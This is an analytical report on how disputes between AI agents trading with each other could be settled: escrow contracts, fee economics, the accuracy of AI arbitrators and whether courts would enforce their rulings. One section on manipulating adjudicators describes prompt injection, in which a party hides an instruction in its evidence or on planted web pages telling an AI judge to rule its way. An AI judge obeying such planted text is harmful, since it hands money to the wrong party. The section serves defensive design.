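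Stone's worked example also raises doubts about how panels would share losses. A small business asks its agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland without specifying the state. The agent books one in Maine instead of Oregon, then flags the mistake. A panel of AI arbitrators finds the agent's choice reasonable but still refunds the buyer $175. The hotel supplied the room that the agent ordered, so it is hard to see why it should bear 70% of the loss. Stone intends later panels to follow such rulings or explain why a case differs, so a bad result could spread.

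Tomašev and colleagues require a ruling only if the buyer challenges the work and an automatic check can't settle the matter. The panel's decision then releases the money or takes it from the party at fault. If someone finds an error after the challenge period, the supplier keeps its payment and only its reputation score changes. That suits an $80 batch, but it is a poor remedy for a fault that stays hidden until it has corrupted a whole product catalogue.

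Card purchases made by agents follow the ordinary rules for sales where the buyer does not present the card, according to Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services. Under these rules, the merchant bears the loss unless it wins the dispute or a secure form of authentication has shifted liability for fraud to the cardholder's bank. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin also expects merchants to bear the loss in practice.

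Card networks have started to write rules for AI agents, but not for resolving disputes over agents' purchases. According to Chargeflow, Visa's rules of October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for what a registered agent provider does and add duties for agent platforms. The rules contain no separate procedure for disputes over agent purchases. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents. This protects the cardholder, but Chargeflow notes that American Express has not said what happens to the merchant.

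Companies often pay each other by bank transfer, which has no equivalent way to reverse a payment over bad goods. Under the US state law that Goodwin describes, a company and its bank can agree on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the company generally has to honour the payment even if nobody authorised it. A retailer that pays its supplier by wire can't ask the bank to reverse the payment over bad labels, so it needs escrow more.

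### Appeals

Under Stone's rules, the losing side can appeal once. It has 12 hours to do so if the transaction was worth up to $1,000, or 48 hours if it was worth more. Five arbitrators from a different part of the pool hear the appeal, with a quorum of four, and their decision is final.

Twelve hours is short for a step that only a principal or its delegate can take. If the ruling arrives at 8 p.m. on Friday, the right to appeal ends at 8 a.m. on Saturday. The draft also does not say that the escrow must wait until this period ends. A supplier could collect its money and move it before the retailer appeals, leaving the second panel nothing to redistribute. The escrow software should hold the payment until the last appeal is over.

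Kotecha's custody log is supposed to make appeals possible, but the draft has no appeal stage. That may be the right choice for small claims, since a second hearing over an $80 batch could easily cost more than the batch. For a $5,000 claim, however, the parties would need to choose arbitration rules that allow a review.

### When it pays to file

Stone sets the filing fee at 10% of the transaction's value, even if only part of it is in dispute. The fee is between $1 and $100 for transactions up to $1,000, and between $50 and $1,000 for larger ones. The filer gets back the whole fee if it wins, half if it loses but brought new evidence, and nothing if the panel considers the claim frivolous.

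Suppose the retailer recovers *V* dollars if it wins and forfeits *L* dollars if it loses. With a probability *p* of winning, filing pays on average if

*pV* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L* / (*V* + *L*).

If the two firms recorded the $800 order as a single transaction, the fee is $80, the price of the one bad batch. Recording each batch separately reduces the fee to $8.

| How the firms recorded the order | Fee | Part forfeited after a loss | Chance of winning needed |
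|---|---|---|---|
| One transaction of $800 | $80 | All | More than 50% |
| One transaction of $800 | $80 | Half | More than 33% |
| Ten transactions of $80 | $8 | All | More than 9% |
| Ten transactions of $80 | $8 | Half | More than 5% |

The loser also pays the arbitrators 2% of the transaction's value, which is $16 for the whole order or $1.60 for a batch. This fee raises the first threshold to 55% and the third to 11%.

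The single transaction may be an even worse choice than these figures suggest. To refund one batch out of ten, the panel would have to split the escrow, giving 10% to the retailer and 90% to the supplier. In the hotel case, Stone treats a split as a partial loss, and the buyer forfeits half its fee even though it recovered most of its money. If arbitrators applied the same rule here, a retailer that was completely right about batch six would recover $80 and forfeit $40. It would need a two-thirds chance of winning to justify risking the full fee.

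Recording the whole order as a single transaction also delays both disputes and payment. The draft allows disputes only over delivered transactions, so the retailer might have to wait for batch ten before it could complain about batch six. The escrow must then hold the full $800 until the case ends, including $720 for work that nobody disputes. Recording each part separately is clearly better for an order delivered in parts.

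Separate transactions do not help with very small jobs. If a task costs $2, the $1 minimum fee is half its price, and the buyer needs at least a one-in-three chance of winning for filing to be worthwhile. A filer loses a quarter of its fee if it withdraws before the evidence stage opens, and three-quarters if it withdraws afterwards ($20 or $60 on an $80 fee).

An appeal costs 1.5 times the original fee, or $120 for the whole order and $12 for a batch. The draft does not specify whether the winner of an appeal also recovers the original fee. If a successful appeal returned only the appeal fee and the $80, the retailer would need a 60% chance of winning to break even on an appeal for the whole order, and a 13% chance for a batch.

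The same formula applies to the bonds that Tomašev and colleagues propose. Suppose the supplier deposits $400 at the start to cover all ten batches, and the retailer must match that amount to challenge one of them. If the loser forfeits its bond, the retailer needs an 83% chance of winning back its $80 to break even. With a separate $40 bond for each batch, it needs 33%. Bonds discourage weak challenges, but a bond for the whole job would also protect a supplier that delivers one bad batch in ten. A buyer with little cash might be unable to challenge at all.

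Cardholders usually pay nothing to file a dispute, so any chance of winning makes filing worthwhile. Free filing protects people with small claims, but merchants have to pay to investigate weak ones.

### Escrow under ERC-8183

A dispute procedure needs something that holds the money and releases it according to the ruling. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), still a draft, proposes a standard escrow contract for the Ethereum blockchain. Each job has a client that pays, a provider that does the work and an evaluator that judges it. Each role is filled by a blockchain address, which can belong to a person, an agent or other software.

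The client creates the job and pays the price into escrow, and the provider submits a hash or some other reference to its work. Only the evaluator can then mark the job complete, which pays the provider, or reject it, which refunds the client. Both decisions are final. The evaluator can also reject a job before the provider submits anything. If it did that just before delivery in the labelling deal, the supplier would have spent $50 on the batch and would receive nothing.

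The contract also can't split a payment. If the firms recorded the $800 order as one job, the evaluator would have to either approve payment for a bad batch or refuse payment for nine good ones, so the firms would need to record each batch as a separate job.

Crapis and colleagues argue that this arrangement protects the provider, because the client can't take its money back once the work has been submitted. But they also allow the client to act as the evaluator. In that case, the retailer could receive the labels, reject them and collect its refund. The draft also allows a safer option, in which the evaluator is a program that waits for the result of a dispute procedure. The firms could then hold an appeal before that program reports the final result to the escrow.

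### Internet Court

Companies have tried to combine escrow and dispute resolution in one package. The Sociable (2026) reports that 27 of them launched Internet Court, an open standard for disputes between agents, on 10 July 2026. The article discloses a commercial tie to one of the companies it covers. The GenLayer Foundation, which leads the group, backs a blockchain on which several AI models vote on questions that ordinary code can't decide. Other members include the cryptocurrency exchange OKX and Matter Labs, which develops blockchain software.

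The standard mostly connects existing protocols for identity, negotiation, contracts and payment, including ERC-8183. GenLayer and two older services, Kleros and UMA, handle disputes. Tessl's *internet-court-skill*, a directory page for the consortium's software, mostly lists copies of tools the members had already built, such as digital wallets, cloud services and escrow programs.

Internet Court's *internetcourt* (2026), a set of instructions for agents dating from March, before the consortium launched, describes how a case would run. One party creates an agreement with a statement that the AI jury can later judge, such as "The deliverable meets the agreed specification". That party also writes the jury's guidelines and the rules on evidence. The other party accepts. If both later propose the same outcome, the contract pays out immediately. Otherwise either can raise a dispute, and each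 submits evidence. The jury decides for one side or finds the evidence insufficient.

Three of these rules could easily lead to unfair results. When the jury can't decide, the money goes to whoever created the agreement. Yet the instructions describe this verdict as a win for neither party, and advise creators to tell the jury to prefer it when the evidence is ambiguous. In the sample agreement, the creator is the party that delivers the work, so a supplier could profit by writing a vague statement.

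Each side may submit evidence only once. Anyone can read a submission on the blockchain, and the jury starts work as soon as both sides have submitted. The side that submits second can therefore answer the other's case without facing a reply, so both have a reason to wait until just before the deadline.

The jury accepts only plain text, without files or links, and the sample agreement limits each side to 10,000 characters. That is too little space for 200 product records and their labels, so the retailer and supplier would have to describe the evidence and ask the jury to trust their descriptions.

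There is little public evidence that agents use these systems for real disputes. The March version of Internet Court runs on a test network with play money, and the page that hosts its instructions lists four installations. SourcePulse's *internet-court-skill*, an automated summary of the consortium's software, shows that 1,151 people had bookmarked the project by late August 2026. But it lists no reported problems or proposed changes in the previous 30 days, which would be unusual for heavily used software.

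There is somewhat more evidence of payments. *ERC-8183* (Noda, 2026), a blog post named after the standard, puts payments between agents through the system behind the standard at $3 million. The figure comes from an infrastructure company's blog and does not show how many of the payments were disputed. In the online discussion of the ERC-8183 standard, the developers of one evaluator service say it is still on a test network and awaiting a security audit. The 15,420 completed cases in the profile of an AI arbitrator in Kotecha's draft are sample data to illustrate the format.

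### Floods of filings

Agents can produce complaints as fast as they produce orders. If the retailer's faulty acceptance test runs on 500 orders, its agents could file thousands of claims in an afternoon, all with the same mistake. A hostile company could file bad claims deliberately. At $8 a filing, disputing all ten batches costs it at most $80 in fees, plus $16 for the arbitrators, and withholds $800 from the supplier while the cases are open.

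Stone recognises that a rich adversary could keep paying the fees. One suggested defence is to limit a principal's filings to 0.5% of its transactions over the previous 30 days. Read literally, this means a company needs 200 transactions in that period before it can dispute one. A retailer whose only business that month was the ten-batch order couldn't file at all. A retailer with 5,000 batches could file 25 times, far fewer than the number of rejections in the sampling example. Elsewhere in the draft, Stone considers the fees too low only if parties dispute more than 5% of transactions, which is ten times the limit.

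A better limit would allow every company a few filings regardless of its size, and raise the fee with each claim it loses. Dispute services could also group complaints with the same cause. If 500 suppliers say the same reference answers are wrong, one hearing on those answers should settle most of the cases.

A large number of card payment disputes hurts merchants even when an outside guarantee repays their losses. Chargeflow reports that disputes over agent purchases still count towards the ratios that Visa and Mastercard use to identify problem merchants.

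### When someone does not respond

Every procedure needs a default for when a party or an adjudicator fails to act, and the designs choose very different ones.

| Who is silent | Design | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, after delivery | ADRP | The supplier gets it after the agreed period, 72 hours in the draft's example |
| Buyer, after delivery | Google DeepMind proposal | The supplier gets it after the challenge period |
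| Evaluator, after delivery | ERC-8183 | The client gets it once the job expires |
| Party that receives a claim | Agentic Dispute Protocol | The service may rule for the claimant |
| Adjudicator | ADRP, in its table of limits | The buyer gets it |
| Adjudicator | ADRP, in its main text | The escrow keeps it and a new panel takes over |

Whoever benefits from a default outcome has a reason to cause it. Under ERC-8183, a client that controls the evaluator can keep both the labels and the $80 without rejecting the work, simply by doing nothing until the deadline passes. Where silence favours the supplier, the supplier can deliver the evening before a long holiday and hope nobody checks in time. Setting the deadline in working days would help, as would an automatic test that raises a flag.

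Stone gives two conflicting rules for late adjudicators. Under the rule in the table, the buyer gets a refund if a panel misses its deadline, which is only four hours for small transactions. A buyer with a weak case would then want to overload the panel until time runs out. In the text, Stone warns against this because money would change hands just because an adjudicator was absent. The text recommends holding the money and appointing a new panel, though the parties may agree on a refund in advance. The rule in the text is better, but a developer who worked from the table would build the refund rule. The two firms should write their choice into the agreement.

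Holding the money indefinitely is also risky. AgentCourt, a small open-source project, resolves disputes with a program that runs in a local developer mode. If someone raises a dispute while the program is offline, the money stays locked until it runs again. If the developer abandoned the project, the money might stay locked for good. An escrow should therefore name a second adjudicator and a date for that adjudicator to take over.

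A party can also disappear for good. If the supplier vanishes, the retailer can recover what is in escrow and any bond the supplier deposited. If the retailer vanishes after delivery, the supplier still gets paid under a rule that treats silence as acceptance. Internet Court lets anyone cancel an agreement after 90 days of inactivity, and lets anyone trigger a default decision if one side submits no evidence by the deadline. Its instructions do not specify which side wins a default decision.

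Stone stops a dispute and refunds the buyer if either company loses its legal capacity, for example because it dissolves or comes under sanctions. It does the same if a company's certificate of capacity expires. A buyer that expected to lose could let its own certificate lapse and get its money back. The draft would be safer if the escrow held the money until the company renewed its certificate or a court took over.

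### Rulings that no court will enforce

If the disputed money is already in escrow, software can pay the winner without a court. Courts matter when the award is larger than the escrow, or when the loser sues to get its money back. The main reason to avoid courts is speed. The average US civil dispute takes 344 days, according to The Sociable.

Kotecha describes the protocol's awards as "cryptographically signed and legally binding", but whether an award is binding depends on the parties' agreement and the applicable law, not on the signature. The draft also cites a "Federal Dispute Act" as the basis for enforcing awards, but the US statute is the Federal Arbitration Act. A company should have a lawyer check the wording before relying on such a document.

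Stone is more cautious and forbids adopters from presenting ADRP as a guarantee that a court will order arbitration. The draft covers only business disputes within the United States and advises adopters to get a written legal opinion wherever they operate. If a party argues that the underlying agreement was never valid, the procedure pauses until another legal forum decides.

Courts commonly refuse to enforce an arbitration award if the losing side had no proper notice of the dispute or no chance to present its case. ADRP has no notice message, so awards made under it could be unenforceable. Default rulings under Kotecha's draft carry the same risk, because the dispute service might send the notice to an agent instance that no longer runs. The two firms can reduce this risk by naming an address that a person monitors and agreeing that a notice counts only if it goes there. In a dispute over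 $80, neither firm is likely to go to court, so the escrow payout will usually be final.

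## Choosing who decides the dispute

The two firms should agree who will settle disputes like the one over batch six before they start trading, because a firm that already has a weak case will prefer whichever adjudicator is most likely to get it wrong. They have five main options:

| Adjudicator | Cost and speed | Evidence of accuracy | Who could influence it | Force in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
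| Fixed code | Almost free; seconds | Exact, but only for what the record can prove | Whoever writes the test | Moves the escrow but produces no award |
| One AI model | Cheap; minutes | At best 73% and 78% in two tests of small models | Its developer; anyone who supplies evidence | Doubtful unless a person makes the decision |
| Panel of AI models | Several times the cost of one model; minutes to hours | At best 71% and 80% in the same tests | Whoever picks the panel | Doubtful unless a person makes the decision |
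| Human arbitrator | Most expensive; days to months | Usually the standard for testing the others | Parties that bring repeat business | Strongest |
| Vote by token holders | A bond and the voters' rewards; days | Hard to measure without an outside standard | People who hold many tokens | Doubtful |

UMA and Kleros both settle disputes by a vote of people who hold a digital token. On UMA, someone proposes an answer to a question and deposits a bond. The answer stands if nobody challenges it in time. Otherwise, token holders vote, and those with more tokens have more votes. Kleros draws a small jury at random from people who have deposited its token, and jurors who vote against the majority lose part of their deposit. Jurors therefore gain by voting as they expect the others to, whether or not that answer is correct.

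### How closely AI models match a token vote

Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, uses UMA to decide which bets won. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found that users had disputed 558 of about 140,600 markets, or about 0.4%. For the 259 disputed markets that had a final result, they asked five language models to search the web and decide the outcome under Polymarket's rules. They ran each model three times and used its majority answer.

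| Model | Matched the final result | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o changed its answer at least once in more than a third of cases. As with repeated tests of a batch, the firms should fix the number of runs in advance and count all of them. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate. Qwen Max nearly always gave the same answer when rerun, but it differed from the final result in about one case in nine.

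A model can also agree with the final result and still be wrong, because the result itself may be wrong. In one market, with over $200 million in trading, people bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and bettors disagreed over whether that was a suit. UMA's voters decided that it was not. A model that answered "No" would count as correct in the study, even if the voters were wrong. Suppose the vote is right in 80% of yes-or-no disputes and a model agrees with it 90% of the time. The model could be right in as few as 70% of disputes, if it disagrees only when the vote is right, or as many as 90%, if it disagrees only when the vote is wrong.

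The 90% may also overstate the models' ability. Wen and colleagues don't report how many disputes ended in "No". If 85% did, a program that always answered "No" would nearly match the best models. The prompt told the models to use only information from before the decision, but nothing else enforced this, so a search could have turned up reports of the result. The paper's example of a typical case history is "proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved", which suggests that in some cases nobody challenged the second proposal and no vote took place.

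A model that predicts the vote is still useful to a party whose contract makes the vote final. The retailer could use one to estimate its chance of winning before it pays to file.

The models could not predict from the rules which markets would end in a dispute. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, so guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy ranged from 40% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude caught 34% of the disputed markets and wrongly flagged about 20% of the others. Disputes are so rare that, at those rates, only about one in 150 of the markets it flagged across the whole site would be disputed. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes depend more on later events and conflicting reports than on the wording of the rules. For the labelling deal, asking a model whether the contract is likely to cause trouble is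 therefore a poor substitute for clear acceptance criteria and a dispute procedure.

### How closely AI models match human rulings

*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) compared three small models with human decision-makers in 104 Indian motor-insurance disputes and 351 internet domain-name disputes. AI models first sorted each case into agreed facts, points of disagreement, arguments and demands. The three models then named the stronger party without seeing the human decision.

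A majority vote of the three models scored highest on insurance, at 80%. Always choosing the policyholder would have scored 66%. On domain names, GPT-4o-mini did best with 73%, compared with 67% for always choosing the complainant. The prompt made a large difference. On insurance, Mistral-7B scored 44% when asked directly for the stronger party and 77% when told to rate each argument first.

Before an escrow can pay out, the adjudicator has to decide more than which party has the stronger case. For batch six, the adjudicator has to decide separately whether the retailer gets back its $80 and whether it also gets $40 from the bond. Pawar and colleagues also tested this kind of decision, and the best accuracy was 63% for both types of dispute. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 60% on insurance disputes and 58% on domain-name disputes.

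Even these scores may be too high. The summaries came from published decisions, whose writers may have described the facts in a way that supported their conclusions, and Pawar and colleagues excluded insurance disputes without a clear winner. However, today's best models are far more capable than the three tested, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would do.

The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. In the domain-name cases, all three models favoured the complainant, and Mistral sided with them in all but two cases. Even in the setting that Pawar and colleagues rated best overall, the model ruled for the respondent in only 31% of the cases the respondent had won. If a judge with that bias heard the labelling disputes, a supplier that had done its work properly would usually lose because the retailer had filed first.

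### What a panel adds

Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is

C(5, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(5 − *k*).

A panel of five judges decides by majority vote, and each judge is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chances of exactly three, four and five correct votes are 20.5%, 41.0% and 32.8%, so the panel is right 94% of the time. If the judges are instead five copies of one model that make the same mistakes, they always agree, and the panel is right 80% of the time at five times the cost of a single judge.

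Most real panels will be somewhere in between. The middle column below assumes that all the judges fail together on 10% of cases and make their other mistakes independently:

| Number of judges, each right 80% of the time | Independent errors | Half of each judge's errors shared by all | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% | 80% |
| 9 | 98% | 90% | 80% |

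No panel in the middle column can exceed 90%, however many judges it has.

The domain-name cases show how much shared errors can reduce a majority's accuracy. When the three models rated the arguments first, they scored 67%, 72% and 73%. With independent errors, their majority would have been right about 79% of the time, but it scored 71%, below the two better models alone. On insurance, the same calculation gives 83%, close to the actual 80%. The models came from Mistral, Meta and OpenAI, so choosing models from different developers does not guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

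Several models from one developer are probably a worse choice, because they tend to share training data and methods. The two firms could test a proposed panel on old disputes with known answers and count how often each pair of models makes the same mistake. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, two models with independent errors would both be wrong in 4% of cases. If both are actually wrong in 15% of cases, the second model adds little.

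Adding judges makes wrong decisions more likely when each judge is wrong more often than right. A respondent who deserves to win has a 31% chance of winning with one judge like the model in the domain-name test, but only an 18% chance with five such judges deciding independently. The firms should therefore test the panel separately on cases the buyer should win and cases the supplier should win.

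Split votes on a panel can also show which cases need a closer look. Stone's ADRP requires four of five votes to override the delivery record, although it also describes the panel as "3 of 5". With five independent judges who are each right 80% of the time, at least four agree on the right answer in 74% of cases and on the wrong one in 0.7%. The remaining 26% could go to a person. Five identical copies of one judge would never disagree, so they would all be wrong in 20% of cases, with no split vote to flag the error.

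### AI arbitrators in use

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a service for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Both parties must opt in. The software summarises their claims and evidence, and they check the summaries. The software then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and issues. The parties never see the analysis or the draft, so they can't point out a mistake in either before the award is final.

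The association claims that the service cuts costs by 35% to 45% and resolves disputes 20% to 25% faster, but its description gives no accuracy figure. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) traces the savings figures to early testing. The service had not issued an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association claimed a larger gain in speed to the reporter of Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), saying that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of 40% to 50%.

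### Whether a court will enforce the result

Courts and legislators have so far insisted that a person decide. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes what the law firm calls the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning. A medical clinic had claimed CAD 1,225,000 from a Quebec health authority, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late. Every legal source cited in the award was fictitious. The arbitrator said he had written the decision himself and only asked an AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. The court still found that he had improperly delegated his role. It accepted that minor use of AI might not invalidate an award, but here the invented sources were central to the reasoning.

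California has gone further with a law that, from January 2027, bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI, according to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026). An analysis for the California Assembly lists the American Arbitration Association as an opponent of the bill. It is unclear whether an arbitrator who starts from an AI draft and revises it has delegated part of the decision. French law allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator, which seems to rule out a panel made up entirely of models.

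US federal law is less settled. The legal scholar Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that it is questionable whether an award can be enforced if no human signs off on it. But federal law gives courts few grounds for overturning an award, and another scholar, David Horton, doubts that one invented citation would be enough. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a party accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case. A federal court in California dismissed the challenge without ruling on the accusation, partly because the amount in dispute was below the $75,000 it needed for jurisdiction. A challenge over one labelling order would face the same obstacle.

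Firms that want a cheap AI ruling can limit the legal risk by making the ruling a condition for releasing money from escrow and keeping the right to take the case to a human arbitrator afterwards. The party that wants to recover money already paid would then have to decide whether arbitration is worth the expense.

### How parties can manipulate an adjudicator

**Hidden instructions.** Either party can hide an instruction to the judge in its evidence, such as a product description that ends with an order to rule for the supplier. A judge that searches the web, as the models in the Polymarket study did, may also read pages planted by people with money on the result. Internet Court's restriction to plain text doesn't keep instructions out, because they can be written in plain text.

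One possible defence is to extract the facts into fixed fields so that the judge never reads the original files. But the extraction software can make mistakes or follow the same planted instruction. In one of the insurance cases, the summary attributed to the insurer an argument that helped the policyholder. The judging model rated the argument weak and wrongly sided with the policyholder. Letting both parties check the summaries, as the American Arbitration Association does, is more promising, because each has a reason to look for tricks in the other's evidence. Neither the Polymarket study nor DRAssist tested its models against planted instructions.

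**A judge from the same developer as one party's agent** may find that agent's reasoning persuasive because it would make the same mistakes. In ContractSim, Claude Opus 5.5 assessed breaches by Claude Opus 5. It classified most of that model's breaches as a supplier as deliberate, so it was not obviously lenient, but no independent judge checked its work. Stone proposes choosing arbitrators from different model providers, operators and jurisdictions, looking for pairs whose rulings are suspiciously similar, and having an independent panel audit a random sample. ADRP also requires AI arbitrators to disclose which models they use. These measures have yet to go through the draft's 90-day trial. Until then, the firms can give a judge old cases twice, swapping the parties' names and the order of their evidence the second time, and reject the judge if its verdicts change.

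**Voters with a stake in the result.** Someone who bets on a market and also holds UMA tokens can vote for their own bet. After the decision on Zelenskyy's suit, traders complained that a few large holders had too much power, though UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation. Rewards for voting with the majority do little to stop this if large holders cast most of the votes. Barring people from voting on markets they have bet on would help only if the service could find out who owns each account. Wen and colleagues suggest using models to assist the vote, and publishing a model's verdict could at least draw attention to a strange result. However, they tested only whether models agree with past results and did not test whether models can expose a manipulated one. Stone leaves token-based panels to a later version, pending legal review and a way to stop one person from posing as many.

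**Bias towards frequent users.** A retailer that brings 500 cases a year is worth more to a dispute service than a supplier that appears once, so the service may favor the retailer. ADRP draws arbitrators at random with a method that outsiders can verify, so neither party chooses them. But SwarmSync selects the pool, and if the pool is biased, the draw will be too. AI models can also pick up bias from their training data. The American Arbitration Association's tool was trained on more than 1,500 past construction awards. In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, the lawyer Omer Er warns that these awards contain past human biases, and that the human arbitrator has to actively correct the draft instead of just endorsing it.

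A frequent user can also learn which arguments work with the judge. The association sells a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same AI to predict an outcome from one party's submission. A company with many disputes could use it to test and improve its arguments, while a small supplier might first encounter the system in a real case. Dispute services could reduce this advantage by giving both parties access to the simulator, and could publish how often frequent users win so that others can look for bias.

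### Which adjudicator suits which dispute

| Dispute | Suitable adjudicator |
|---|---|
| Whether a file arrived or a payment exceeded its limit | Code, with a short period for objections |
| Whether 18 labels in one $80 batch are wrong | A panel of models with different weaknesses, and a person if the votes are close |
| Whether a public event happened | A model with agreed sources, or a token vote if the evidence can be public and the voters have little at stake |
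| What an unclear term means across many orders | A person, whose ruling applies to all of them |
| Whether the supplier acted in bad faith | A person who can question both firms |
| A claim for more money than the escrow holds | A human arbitrator under recognised rules |

Whether Stone's $1,000 limit for AI panels is sensible depends on how much more accurate a human arbitrator would be. Suppose the arbitrator is right 95% of the time and charges $100 more than the AI. If the AI is a single model that is right 80% of the time, the arbitrator improves a deserving party's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, which is worth the extra $100 when more than about $670 is at stake. If the AI is a panel that is right 94% of the time, at least $10,000 would need to be at stake. These accuracy figures are assumptions, but they show why the firms should test for shared errors before they set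 a limit.

A limit based on the value of a single transaction can also miss the largest risks. If 500 disputes over $80 each depend on the same reference answers, an AI judge that misinterprets those answers could send $40,000 to the wrong parties. A person should therefore hear any such group of disputes, and any dispute that could set a rule for later orders.

People can check the remaining AI rulings by sampling. In 50 randomly chosen rulings, a reviewer should find about three mistakes if the panel is right 94% of the time, but about ten if its five judges make identical errors and are right only 80% of the time.

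## Ending an agreement and undoing its effects

A ruling on batch six settles who gets the $80 for that batch, but the supplier still owes four more, and one of the firms may want to end the agreement. What each firm then owes depends on how the agreement ends, so the log has to record why it ended as well as when.

| How it ends | Who brings it about | Labelling agreement | What remains owing |
|---|---|---|---|
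| Completion | Both sides, by performing | The retailer accepts and pays for batch ten | Lasting duties, such as confidentiality |
| Expiry | The date in the agreement | An order for "up to ten" batches lapses after the retailer has requested eight | Payment for the eight |
| Mutual release | Both sides, by signing | Neither firm wants batches seven to ten | Whatever they agree |
| Paid exit | One side, by paying a fixed sum | The supplier pays to drop the remaining batches | The exit payment |
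| Termination for breach | The injured side | The retailer ends the order after repeated failures | Compensation |
| Disappearance or shutdown | Sometimes nobody on purpose | The supplier's agent goes offline | Everything |

Terminating for breach is risky because common-law courts generally allow it only after a serious breach, unless the contract sets another threshold. If the retailer's agent cancelled the whole order over one late batch, the retailer could itself be in breach. A threshold that a program can check, such as two missing batches, avoids a dispute over whether the breach was serious enough.

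If the supplier's agent is shut down, the supplier's company still owes the labels. But a promise that exists only inside the agent can fail after a shutdown. Chan and colleagues give the example of a commitment made by modifying an agent's weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so that it takes the promised action. The user can escape this commitment by switching the agent off. An escrow or a bond still works after a shutdown, because someone else controls the money.

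### Leaving for a price

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposed letting either side leave at any time by paying a decommitment penalty, which the contract sets in advance for each side. The contract is nearly binding if the penalties are high and not binding at all if they are zero. In the original Contract Net, a program could cancel a task halfway through without penalty. That worked because the programs shared a goal and needed no compensation for wasted work, which is not true of two companies.

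Instead of setting an exit price, a contract can include clauses for foreseeable events, but Sandholm and Lesser object that the possible combinations of events multiply quickly. With an exit price, the supplier does not have to prove that its costs have risen. Its agent can also bid on a rough estimate, do the full calculation only if it wins, and pay to leave if the job no longer looks worthwhile.

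Put in dollars, their worked example has a buyer who may later find the same work elsewhere for $0 to $100 and a supplier who may find another customer paying $0 to $110, with all amounts in each range equally likely. The buyer expects to pay $50 elsewhere and the supplier expects to earn $55, so no binding price suits both. If they instead agree on $52.50, with a penalty of $30 if the buyer leaves and $20 if the supplier does, the buyer's expected cost falls to about $46 and the supplier's expected income rises to about $62, because each can still take an unusually good outside offer.

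However, a party may hold on in the hope that the other leaves first. The supplier in this example has to decide before it knows what the buyer will do. The buyer will leave if its outside offer is below $22.50, which has a 22.5% chance of happening. If the supplier has an outside offer of *b* dollars, leaving gives it *b* − 20. Staying gives it, on average,

0.225 × (*b* + 30) + 0.775 × 52.50,

because if the buyer leaves, the supplier collects $30 and can still take its outside offer. Leaving is better only when *b* exceeds about $87. A supplier that ignored the buyer's possible exit would leave at anything above $72.50.

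Suppose the supplier's outside offer is $80 and the buyer's is $30. If the supplier left, it would keep $60 instead of $52.50, and the buyer would pay a net $10 instead of $52.50. But the supplier waits for a payment that never comes, so both stay in the contract even though both would be better off without it. A neutral service could reduce this waste by privately asking both sides whether they want a free release and revealing the answers only if both say yes.

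Exits can also be wasteful, because the party that leaves may gain less than the other loses. Sandholm and Lesser nevertheless prove that, under fairly mild conditions on the outside offers, for any binding contract there is one with exit penalties that gives both sides a higher expected payoff. The proof assumes that both sides calculate correctly and know the odds of each other's outside offers. Real firms seldom know those odds, and the proof does not show how language-model agents would behave.

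A simpler variant lets agents leave without penalty for a short time after signing. The mechanism in *New Mechanism for Multiagent Extensible Negotiations* (Aknine, 2014) lets each agent withdraw at least once without penalty before an agreed point. For the labelling deal, an hour would be enough for the supplier's agent to check its capacity.

### Setting the exit penalty after batch four

Suppose the supplier has delivered four batches when its cost jumps to $130 a batch. If it delivered the other six at $80 each, it would lose $300 and the retailer would gain $240, so the two firms together would be $60 better off if the supplier left the agreement. At the $95 cost in the earlier example, they would be $150 better off together if the supplier finished.

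| Supplier's cost | Exit penalty | Supplier's choice | Supplier's result | Retailer's result | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $130 | $240 | Leave | −$240 | $240 | $0 |
| $130 | $400 | Finish | −$300 | $240 | −$60 |
| $95 | $50 | Leave | −$50 | $50 | $0 |
| $95 | $240 | Finish | −$90 | $240 | $150 |

A penalty of $240 gives the better joint result at either cost. With a $400 penalty, the supplier keeps doing work that costs more than it is worth, and with a $50 penalty it abandons work that is still worth doing.

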